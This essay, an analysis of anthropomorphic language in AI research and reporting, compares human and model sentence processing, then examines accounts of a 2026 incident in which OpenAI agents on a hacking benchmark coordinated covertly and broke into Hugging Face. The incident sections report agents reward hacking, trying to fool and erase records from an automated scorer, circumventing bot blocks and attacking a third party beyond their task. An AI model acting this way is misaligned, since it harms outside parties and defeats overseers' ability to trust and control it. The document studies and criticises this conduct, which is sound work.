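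Newer models do well even when their prompts contain no nested examples. In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) asked people and 31 models questions about sentences such as "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat." For this sentence, the answer to "Whom did the student like?" is "the teacher". People answered 32.3 per cent of these questions correctly, GPT-4.1 90 per cent and GPT-5 98 per cent. The researchers included examples in the models' prompts but deliberately left out the difficult structures.

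### Two ways of underrating a model

Millière and Rathkopf use Lampinen's study to illustrate what they call auxiliary oversight, which means treating a failure as proof that a system lacks a competence when something else may have caused it. They describe three kinds of cause:

- **The task demands an extra skill.** Hu and Frank tested whether models prefer "Every child has studied" to "Every child have studied". Models often did better when the researchers compared the probabilities of the two sentences than when they asked which was better English. Answering the question requires a judgement about grammar, which is a different skill from following it.
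- **The model has too little computation.** A model may fail when it has to answer at once and succeed when it can first write a reasoning trace.
- **Another process interferes.** A small network trained on clock arithmetic had already learned a general method, but memorised answers kept spoiling its results on new problems until further training removed them.

Amouyal and colleagues' results include a good example of a model failing because it did too little computation. After reading "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", many people wrongly say that the man hunted the deer. GPT-5 answered questions about such sentences correctly 32 per cent of the time at low reasoning effort and 87 per cent at high effort. But more reasoning lowered the smallest Qwen model's average score by 25.7 percentage points, so a model that fails with little computation may or may not have the ability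 being tested.

The other bias, which Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism, is refusing to count a successful strategy as competence because people don't use it. In their example, a model that uses a general method unlike ours can add, but one that looks up memorised sums in a table cannot, because it would fail on any sum missing from the table. By this standard, the two parallel paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku used for 36 + 59 count as competence if they work for sums in general.

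If a transformer finds the right subject in new nested sentences of many kinds, it is competent at nested grammar, even though it has direct access to every earlier word while people have to remember them. That access helps explain how the model does it.

One might object that human thinking is the right yardstick, because people are the only undisputed users of language and models learned from human text. Millière and Rathkopf agree that research has to start from human abilities. They reject only the requirement that a model do something the way people do it to count as able to do it.

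### When "the test was unfair" becomes an excuse

If every failure can be blamed on the test conditions, no failure can count against a model. A dispute over letter puzzles came close to this. In one such puzzle, ABC becomes ABE, so MNO should become MNQ, because the last letter moves two places along the alphabet. Webb and colleagues found that language models could match or beat the average person on puzzles like this. Lewis and Mitchell then found that the models did worse with a scrambled alphabet, and concluded that they lacked a general ability to reason by analogy.

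Webb and colleagues replied that a scrambled alphabet requires models to count letters, which they do badly unless they can run a program. Mitchell answered that people solve these puzzles without counting. In an earlier version of their paper, *Anthropocentric bias and the possibility of artificial cognition* (2024), Millière and Rathkopf side with Webb. They argue that people must also track their steps along the alphabet, but can do this easily by looking back at it.

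By their test, a failure is excusable if it comes from parts of the system that play no role when the system succeeds. The test is sensible, but researchers can rarely apply it because they would need to know which parts those are. Critics can also dispute the definitions and say that moving along an unfamiliar alphabet is part of the analogy.

An excuse for a model's failure is more convincing if its defenders predict that the model will do better once a specific obstacle is removed. They should say in advance how to remove it without solving the problem for the model. In the letter puzzles, researchers could print a number beside each letter of the scrambled alphabet. If models still failed, difficulty with counting positions would be a poor explanation. Researchers should also give the same help to a system that clearly lacks the competence. If its score rises just as much, the help is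 supplying the answer.

Lampinen's objection meets the first of these requirements. He identified the preparation the models lacked and supplied it, and they might still have failed. The same objection would be much weaker for the Italian recurrent network. Lakretz and colleagues traced its failure to the same units it uses to get a distant verb right, so even by Millière and Rathkopf's test, it lacked the competence.

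Researchers can also design tests in which unfair conditions are less likely to explain a model's errors. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) uses sentences nested up to six levels deep. Half describe likely events and half describe unlikely ones, such as a mailman seating a waiter. Both halves have the same structure and types of question, so a model that worked out who did what from the grammar alone should score about equally on both.

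At six levels, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 80.9 per cent of the easiest questions correctly for likely events but only 43.0 per cent for unlikely ones. A poorly explained task would presumably have lowered both scores. The model seems to have depended partly on what usually happens, a strategy that fails whenever the unusual happens. It is not chauvinism to mark it down for this. (Part of the gap may be due to vocabulary, because the unlikely sentences also used rarer verbs, such as "echolocated".)

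When the same model could write a reasoning trace first, its scores rose to 94.6 and 91.9 per cent, and most of the gap disappeared. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* had found no reason to think more time or working memory would change how current models handle such sentences, but more computation clearly did for this model. Not every model that Madhusudan and colleagues tested closed the gap between likely and unlikely sentences with extra reasoning.

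### What matched conditions would require

The later experiments don't treat people and models equally either, and the differences now mostly favour the models.

| | Lakretz: students | Lakretz: GPT-2 | Amouyal: people | Amouyal: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Instructions, 40 practice trials per session, feedback | None | Two practice items | A few worked examples |
| Access to the words | One at a time | All earlier words | One at a time | Whole sentence |
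| Task | Spot a mistake | Compare two verb forms | Answer within five seconds | Answer with no time limit |
| Hardest nested sentences | Just above chance | Below chance in one condition | 32.3% correct | GPT-5: 98% correct |

Amouyal and colleagues counted late answers as wrong, so the figure of 32.3 per cent partly measures speed. It doesn't show how well people would understand the same sentences printed on a page.

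Lakretz and colleagues considered fairness in their Italian study. They pointed out that their network was trained on about 80 million words and punctuation marks, more than a child hears in three years, and that long nested sentences are rare for both. These points concern what each had learned before the test, but Lampinen's complaint was about preparation for the test itself.

The scores also need to be comparable. GPT-2 had two verb forms to choose from, so guessing would be right half the time. The students had to catch mistakes, and only 180 of their 540 sentences were meant to be acceptable. A student who noticed this from the feedback and pressed "incorrect" at random two times in three would catch 67 per cent of the wrong verbs without understanding any of the sentences. This makes "just above chance" hard to interpret as a description of the students' performance.

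A better comparison would give people and models the same sentences in the same language, with the same explanation, examples and choice of answers. Even then, the same procedure can be harder for one group. Showing words one at a time burdens a person's memory but makes no difference to a transformer that keeps every word available. Researchers could therefore vary the help they give rather than look for a single fair amount, for example by letting some people reread the sentence and some models write out intermediate steps. They could then judge each group's competence better from its best score, and use the changes in its score to identify what limits its performance.

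### Equal scores from different processes

A person and a model that both got 90 per cent in such an experiment might still have processed the sentences differently. The person may have forgotten a subject in the other 10 per cent, while the model may have been misled by unusual combinations of words. Even similar errors are weak evidence of a shared mechanism. The Italian network and the students both found the inner verb harder, but Lakretz and colleagues doubted that people use the network's mechanism. They also did not rule out that people have a similar limit and fail at three distant subjects instead of two.

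A model can even become less like a person as its score improves. Readers predict upcoming words, which affects how they read, so psychologists use language models to help explain reading. In *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, Oh and Linzen (2025) describe how models have recently become better at predicting the next word but worse at explaining how people read. They attribute this to the models' vast training data and stronger memory for both that data and the text at hand. They recommend giving language models a more human-like memory when the goal is to model human readers.

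An experiment by Jang and colleagues (2026), which Lappin reports, shows that a difference between people and models can stay hidden until the conditions change. People and models rated how natural sentences sounded. With no picture, the ratings of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, correlated closely with people's (0.84). When a picture came first, the model's ratings moved towards the middle of the scale, while people's hardly changed. Jang and colleagues suggest that people can easily ignore a picture when judging a sentence, whereas the model processes the two together.

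## Describing AI incidents as human stories

Researchers can repeat an experiment under fairer conditions, but most people know a real incident only through someone else's account. In January 2026, several large news outlets reported that a chatbot had apologised.

People were using Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of women and girls without their consent. *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI* (Ball, 2026) recounts that when Reuters asked xAI for comment, the press office sent its stock reply, "legacy media lies". The reporters also found a post by Grok that expressed deep regret and added that xAI was "reviewing to prevent future issues", and they apparently took it for a fuller company statement. Grok had written the post because a user asked it for a "heartfelt apology". Reuters later amended its story, but by then Newsweek had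 run a headline about Grok apologising, and CNBC had run one about Grok fixing its "lapses".

Unlike a company spokesman, Grok had no access to information about what xAI was doing, so its sentence about a review was only standard wording for such an apology. The headlines credited xAI with a response it hadn't announced.

Ball's other example comes from a lawsuit against Google, in which lawyers for two publishers quoted the chatbot Gemini as having "confirmed" that a novel, *The Fifth Season*, was in its training data. Ball thinks a model can't know this. That may be too strong, since training can give a model some accurate information about itself, but nobody had shown that it did here. The quotations from the novel that Gemini had just produced were better evidence than its answer.

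### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a language model running in software that lets it carry out commands and work on a task for hours or days. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises that require an agent to retrieve a secret code by using one specified weakness in a program. The designers estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the exercises were impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared software store, and about 700 took part in the attack.

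OpenAI published a technical report in August. It also let three outside researchers study the records on its premises for six days: Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, both non-profits that study risks from AI. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

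Within hours of setting up their main message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the secret code for any exercise. They didn't rely on this, because they expected a scoring program to read their records and fail any agent that had not used the specified weakness. Much of their later work, including the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to get past this check. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the code alone would have been enough.

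Three days after the reports came out, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel retold the story for a general audience in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (2026). The essay described three secret AI civilizations that rose and fell inside OpenAI, and compared two of the coordinating agents to Philip of Macedon and Alexander the Great. Both the essay and complaints about its language spread widely.

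Patel's essay draws on messages from the board and reasoning traces, which may not give the real reasons for what an agent did. OpenAI allowed the investigators to quote only thirty passages from the traces directly, so they paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. Some retellings present these paraphrases as quotations. For example, a popular post by Bregman (2026) gives "it's altruistic to do it" as one agent's own words, but the phrase comes from a paraphrase. Patel keeps the brackets, but his evidence that one agent was "delighted" is a paraphrase beginning with "[Excitement]", a label the investigators supplied.

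The investigators also had to use GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of the transcripts. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they worry that its summaries were too charitable.

### Whether the agents "wanted" anything

The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most new agents joined. Of these, 97 mentioned getting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 mentioned solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. The investigators didn't check these labels in detail, but they write freely about what the agents hoped, believed and were interested in.

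Explaining the agents' behavior by their beliefs and goals is an example of the intentional stance, and it works well here. When Hugging Face rejected requests as coming from bots, agents looked for workarounds. When one way of fooling the scorer failed, they tried others. Someone who knew only that the agents wanted a passing score, and that they falsely believed a scorer would read their records, could have predicted much of this. Without that belief, it is hard to explain why agents that already had the right code kept working for days.

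The neuroscientist Anil Seth rejects such words. In a post reprinted in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (Marcus, 2026), he compares an agent carrying out its code to water running downhill. Water never climbs a hill to reach a lower valley beyond it, but the agents did something like this whenever they spent hours on a tool that earned no points at the time and might help to earn them later. Their code is also a poor guide to what they did, because nobody wrote an instruction to look for Hugging Face passwords.

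How well "wanted" describes a model's behavior depends on the goal attributed to the model. The economist Christian Catalini objected that the model "did not want to escape", and the records support him in one respect, since agents that reached the internet used it to research the test. A reader who thought they wanted to escape would have expected them to lose interest in the test once they were online.

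The classification listed understanding the scorer as the main motive for about 60 per cent of the agents, and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30 per cent. The difference matters for predicting what an agent will do, because an agent looking for an answer should stop when it has one.

OpenAI's own explanation sounds more technical. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* quotes the company naming four patterns, including persistence on seemingly impossible tasks and reward hacking, which is getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. The columnist Parmy Olson prefers this account, and writes in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* that AI systems have no wants or needs. But "persistence" is a human word too, and the two accounts are compatible, because a tendency to persist explains why the agents kept going and a goal helps to predict what they would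 try next.

### Whether they "felt" frustrated

Patel writes that agents given impossible tasks became "super desperate", and that to them it "probably felt like" a week of banging their heads against a wall. Patel describes them as "giddy with excitement" when they found the message board.

The traces do contain exclamations. One agent wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", and another wrote "BOOM! It works" after a successful step in the attack. The investigators say that agents "expressed" excitement and frustration, which describes the text and leaves open whether the agents felt anything. Their example of frustration comes from an agent that found its shared work overwritten, apparently by another agent, which is different from the frustration Patel imagines.

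Patel's reference to a week may have a factual basis. An agent can write in a few hours what would take a person many days, and anybody with the transcripts could measure this. But it doesn't follow that the hours felt long to the agent. The records also don't establish Seth's reply that the agents "do not experience anything". He may well be right, but that depends on which theory of consciousness is correct, and the theories differ on whether machines can be conscious.

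A narrower claim is that failure changed the agents' behaviour the way frustration changes a person's. Reece (2026) quotes OpenAI as reporting that agents rarely "gave up" and that, with more reasoning effort, some tried increasingly risky strategies. Any search that tries the safe options first would show this pattern once they ran out, even though it looks like desperation.

An experiment could separate the effect of repeated failure from the effect of having few options left. Researchers could give two groups of agents the same task and the same list of methods that don't work. One group would read the list in a manual, and the other would have tried each method and failed. If only the second group took greater risks, a lack of options couldn't explain the difference, and repeated failure would have an effect of its own. Researchers could then look for a corresponding change in the activations.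 They can't do this with the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI says it has deactivated and encrypted that model and restricted researchers' access to it.

### Whether they "sacrificed" themselves

The agents themselves used this word. The investigators call some of the agents' experiments "self-risking experiments" because they could ruin an agent's own result. In one type, an agent left behind a script that would send a message to the board when the scorer opened a certain file. The agent's run ended when it submitted its work, so it would never see the message, and a faulty script might make the agent fail. In another, an agent took down the program it was supposed to attack so that an easier copy might load in its place. If the copy didn't load, the agent was unlikely to pass.

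An agent called 53927 agreed to run a test that might restart its system or crash it permanently, and promised to report back. Its transcript ends right after the test. Over the next ten minutes, the other agents expressed increasing certainty that 53927 would not report back, and they warned everyone against repeating the test.

Calling this sacrifice implies that an agent gave up something valuable to help others. In several of the best-documented cases, the agent thought it had little left to lose. Agents called themselves "poisoned" when the secret code had already appeared in their records, because they expected the scorer to fail them for it. Recruiters looked for agents that had almost used up their budgets, and told poisoned ones that they would lose nothing from a test. One agent with a large remaining budget hesitated, then wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice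 rational."

Olson's column shows how much shortening a quotation can change its meaning. She quotes "Emotional check… gut says… sacrifice" from Patel's account and objects that nothing shows that the agent had emotions. In the fuller passage printed by Wijk and colleagues, the agent writes that its gut says not to throw away the remaining budget, and it argues for the sacrifice on the grounds of fairness and a calculation of the benefit to the other agents. The shortened version reads like a burst of loyalty, whereas in the longer one the agent sounds like someone talking himself into something after a colleague has reminded him of a promise, as another agent had just done.

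The agent that first proposed the reporting scripts deleted its own minutes before submitting, because it estimated that the script was more likely to spoil its result than to teach the others anything. A reader would expect this if they thought of the agents as weighing risks against benefits, but not if they thought of them as "brave comrades", another of Patel's phrases that Olson quotes.

The volunteers may also simply have followed instructions. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to work with other agents, and one volunteer wrote, "We should obey collective." To test this, researchers could ask agents to end their runs, once saying that it would benefit other agents and once giving no reason. If the agents agreed equally often in both cases, "obedient" would describe them better than "altruistic".

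Patel's references to death are harder to defend. When a run ends, the agent loses its remaining budget and any notes it hasn't shared. The weights are unchanged, and OpenAI can start another run from them the same day, whereas a person who dies for a cause has no such copy. The agents' own word, "permadeath", fits better. It comes from video games, where it means losing a character for good.

### Whether they formed a "civilization"

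According to Olson, neither report uses this word. The agents did write "collective" and "swarm", but their organisation was more elaborate than either word suggests. The agent that Patel compares to Alexander sent hundreds of assignments. The investigators picked 30 transcripts at random, and 9 belonged to agents that had received work that originated with it.

The agents also developed shared practices. On 9 July, one agent created a personal mailbox on the board, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent created one, apparently independently. That mailbox filled up, and other agents copied the practice. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing their messages cryptographically. Other practices worked badly. Agents could veto one another's plans, but one agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead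 when none came.

"Organisation" would cover all of this. "Civilization" suggests something that lasts and is passed down, but OpenAI had erased the old messages on 6 July by switching to a fresh copy of the software store. The new agents started running late on 7 July, and within about twenty hours some of them were leaving messages again. Patel says that each civilization rose from the ashes of the one before, but the agent that founded the main board did not know that there had been any others.

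Training is a more likely link between successive batches of agents than tradition. OpenAI reports that the research model had gone through training while an earlier message board was in use. Patel explains this himself, and adds that training would have rewarded agents for using the board because it helped them score better. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The word "civilization" hides a practical consequence of this explanation, because deleting a civilization's records might end it. Deleting the messages does not change the model's weights, so a new batch of agents can start again.

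The agents were also much more alike than the members of a society. The investigators noticed that the agents often understood messages that seemed too brief to make sense, perhaps because sender and reader were copies of the same model. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, the LessWrong version of the investigators' report, asked for the name of an agent that had declined to take part, so that people could honour it. But that agent very probably had the same weights as most of those that attacked. Its refusal shows how much one model's behaviour can vary between runs, and is weak evidence that this agent had a better character than the rest.

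### Who gets the blame

Seth thinks that language like Patel's distracts from OpenAI's poor safeguards, misleads people about why the agents acted as they did, and encourages calls for AI rights. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of the AI industry, endorsed this view and cited blunter critics, including the investor Jared Kubin, who wrote that the agents "literally just wrote text files and directory names to a shared drive". Kubin's description is true and a useful corrective to "civilization", but it leaves out what the files were for.

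Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, had objected before Patel's essay appeared. *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (Hurley, 2026) reproduces her post of 28 August, a reply to the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had described agents as "suiciding" for the benefit of the swarm. She asked safety researchers to drop loaded terms such as "suicide" and "self-sacrificing". The term "self-risking experiment" meets her request without losing information, because it describes what the agent did and leaves the motive open. However, the same report later uses the term "peer altruism".

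Patel's story leaves out details that make the worry about responsibility easier to judge. He writes that OpenAI repaired the software store in early July without realising that agents had turned it into a secret communication network. OpenAI says that some of its staff knew. According to its account, an internal team saw an agent using a message board around 26 May. On 27 June, staff investigating an alarm from a monitoring tool traced it to agents using the store as an improvised message board, and advised that the test did not need to stop. The leaders responsible for handling incidents did not grasp the board's significance, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

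The network was not much of a secret, because some people had noticed it and let the run continue. That doesn't fit the story of a plot, which needs people who suspect nothing. Bregman's post repeats that people at OpenAI "didn't realize". By contrast, the Axios headline *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) makes the company the subject. One Useful Thing's *Agency and Agents* describes agents that argue and become "obsessed" with the grader, and it uses such human terms throughout. Yet it reports more carefully that the humans who rebuilt the store had not understood what the messages meant, so describing agents in human terms evidently doesn't force a writer to leave the staff out.

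An account that doesn't present an AI incident as a human story can still leave out the people involved. OpenAI wrote of "dangerous actions that no human directed". Nobody ordered the attack, but people set impossible exercises, switched off safeguards for the test, gave the agents shared access to the store and restarted the runs. Patel mentions several of these failings, and even calls OpenAI "lazy" for not checking how agents had obtained the code.

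Patel answered his critics in an addendum, which *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate* (Wright, 2026) quotes at length. He writes that if he met an alien species that behaved like this, he would not hesitate to call it a civilization. He sees no value in avoiding "the language of intention, motivation, and collaboration" for behaviour that is "impossible to make sense of" without it. (Olson quotes the same sentence with "difficult" in place of "impossible", which is easier to defend.) This is a good argument for "wanted" and "cooperated", but not for "giddy", because the behaviour makes just as much sense without that word.

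Henry Shevlin, also a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argues that "*insufficient* anthropomorphism" also has dangers. In a post that Hurley reproduces, he writes that people who think of these systems as mere tools will expect them to be more inert, passive and dumb than they are. An OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon similarly argued that picturing "guys living in computers" will probably prepare people better for what is coming. Shevlin and Kasirzadeh work for the same company, and Hurley concludes that a person's employer doesn't predict which side they take.

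### Which description predicts more

Shevlin's claim is about prediction, so the incident offers a rough test of it. The table compares what a reader might have expected from a faulty tool with what they might have expected from a group of human conspirators. These expectations were reconstructed in hindsight, and a careful engineer or a suspicious detective might have made better predictions.

| Situation | Faulty tool | Human conspirators | What happened |
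|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI repairs the store and erases the messages | The problem ends | They find another channel | New message boards appeared by 8 July |
| Agents obtain the correct code | They submit it | They fear an inspection and cover their tracks | They looked for ways to fake or erase records |
| People as well as programs can read the records | Nothing in particular | They hide their plans from their supervisors | They tried to fool the scorer and wrote their plans openly in their traces |
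| An agent questions whether the attack is ethical | Nothing in particular | Some of the doubters pull out | Doubts very rarely limited what agents did |

The first two rows support Shevlin. Anyone who thought of the agents as intruders with a goal would have kept watching after the repair. We don't know whether OpenAI's staff thought of the agents as tools, since the company doesn't explain why its staff let the test continue in June.

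The human story is misleading in the other two rows. In every case the investigators saw, agents that reasoned about altering their records meant to deceive the automated scorer, whereas human conspirators would worry about the people in charge. The agents seemed unconcerned that anyone might read their reasoning. An agent's scruples also predict its behaviour less well than a person's would. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, but more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours joined it.

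A plainer description does better in all four rows. OpenAI had trained a model to persist and to work with other agents, rewarded it for high scores and run it in thousands of copies. Patel's essay contains most of this, in passages that got less attention than the one about Alexander the Great. The plainer description still needs goals and beliefs to make sense of the second row, but it does not need feelings, deaths or a civilization.

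Seth and Olson give reasons to think that the wording changes how readers assign blame, but they don't measure the effect. The Grok headlines are evidence that humanlike text can mislead experienced journalists about who said what, but they don't show that a word such as "sacrificed" makes readers more lenient towards a company. Such a word might even make readers blame OpenAI more, for creating something they see as alive and dangerous. As for trust, Jim Everett, a researcher at the University of Kent whom Ball interviewed, points out that people may rely on a system they know to be flawed because they are short of time, and a change of vocabulary wouldn't prevent that.

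This would be easy to test. Researchers could write two accounts of the incident with the same facts in the same order, including the alarm of 27 June. In one, agents "sacrificed themselves for the collective"; in the other, they "ran tests that could end their own runs". Readers would pause at 6 July, when OpenAI has just erased the messages, and predict what the next batch of agents will do. After finishing, they would say how much blame OpenAI deserves and how far they would trust its next model.
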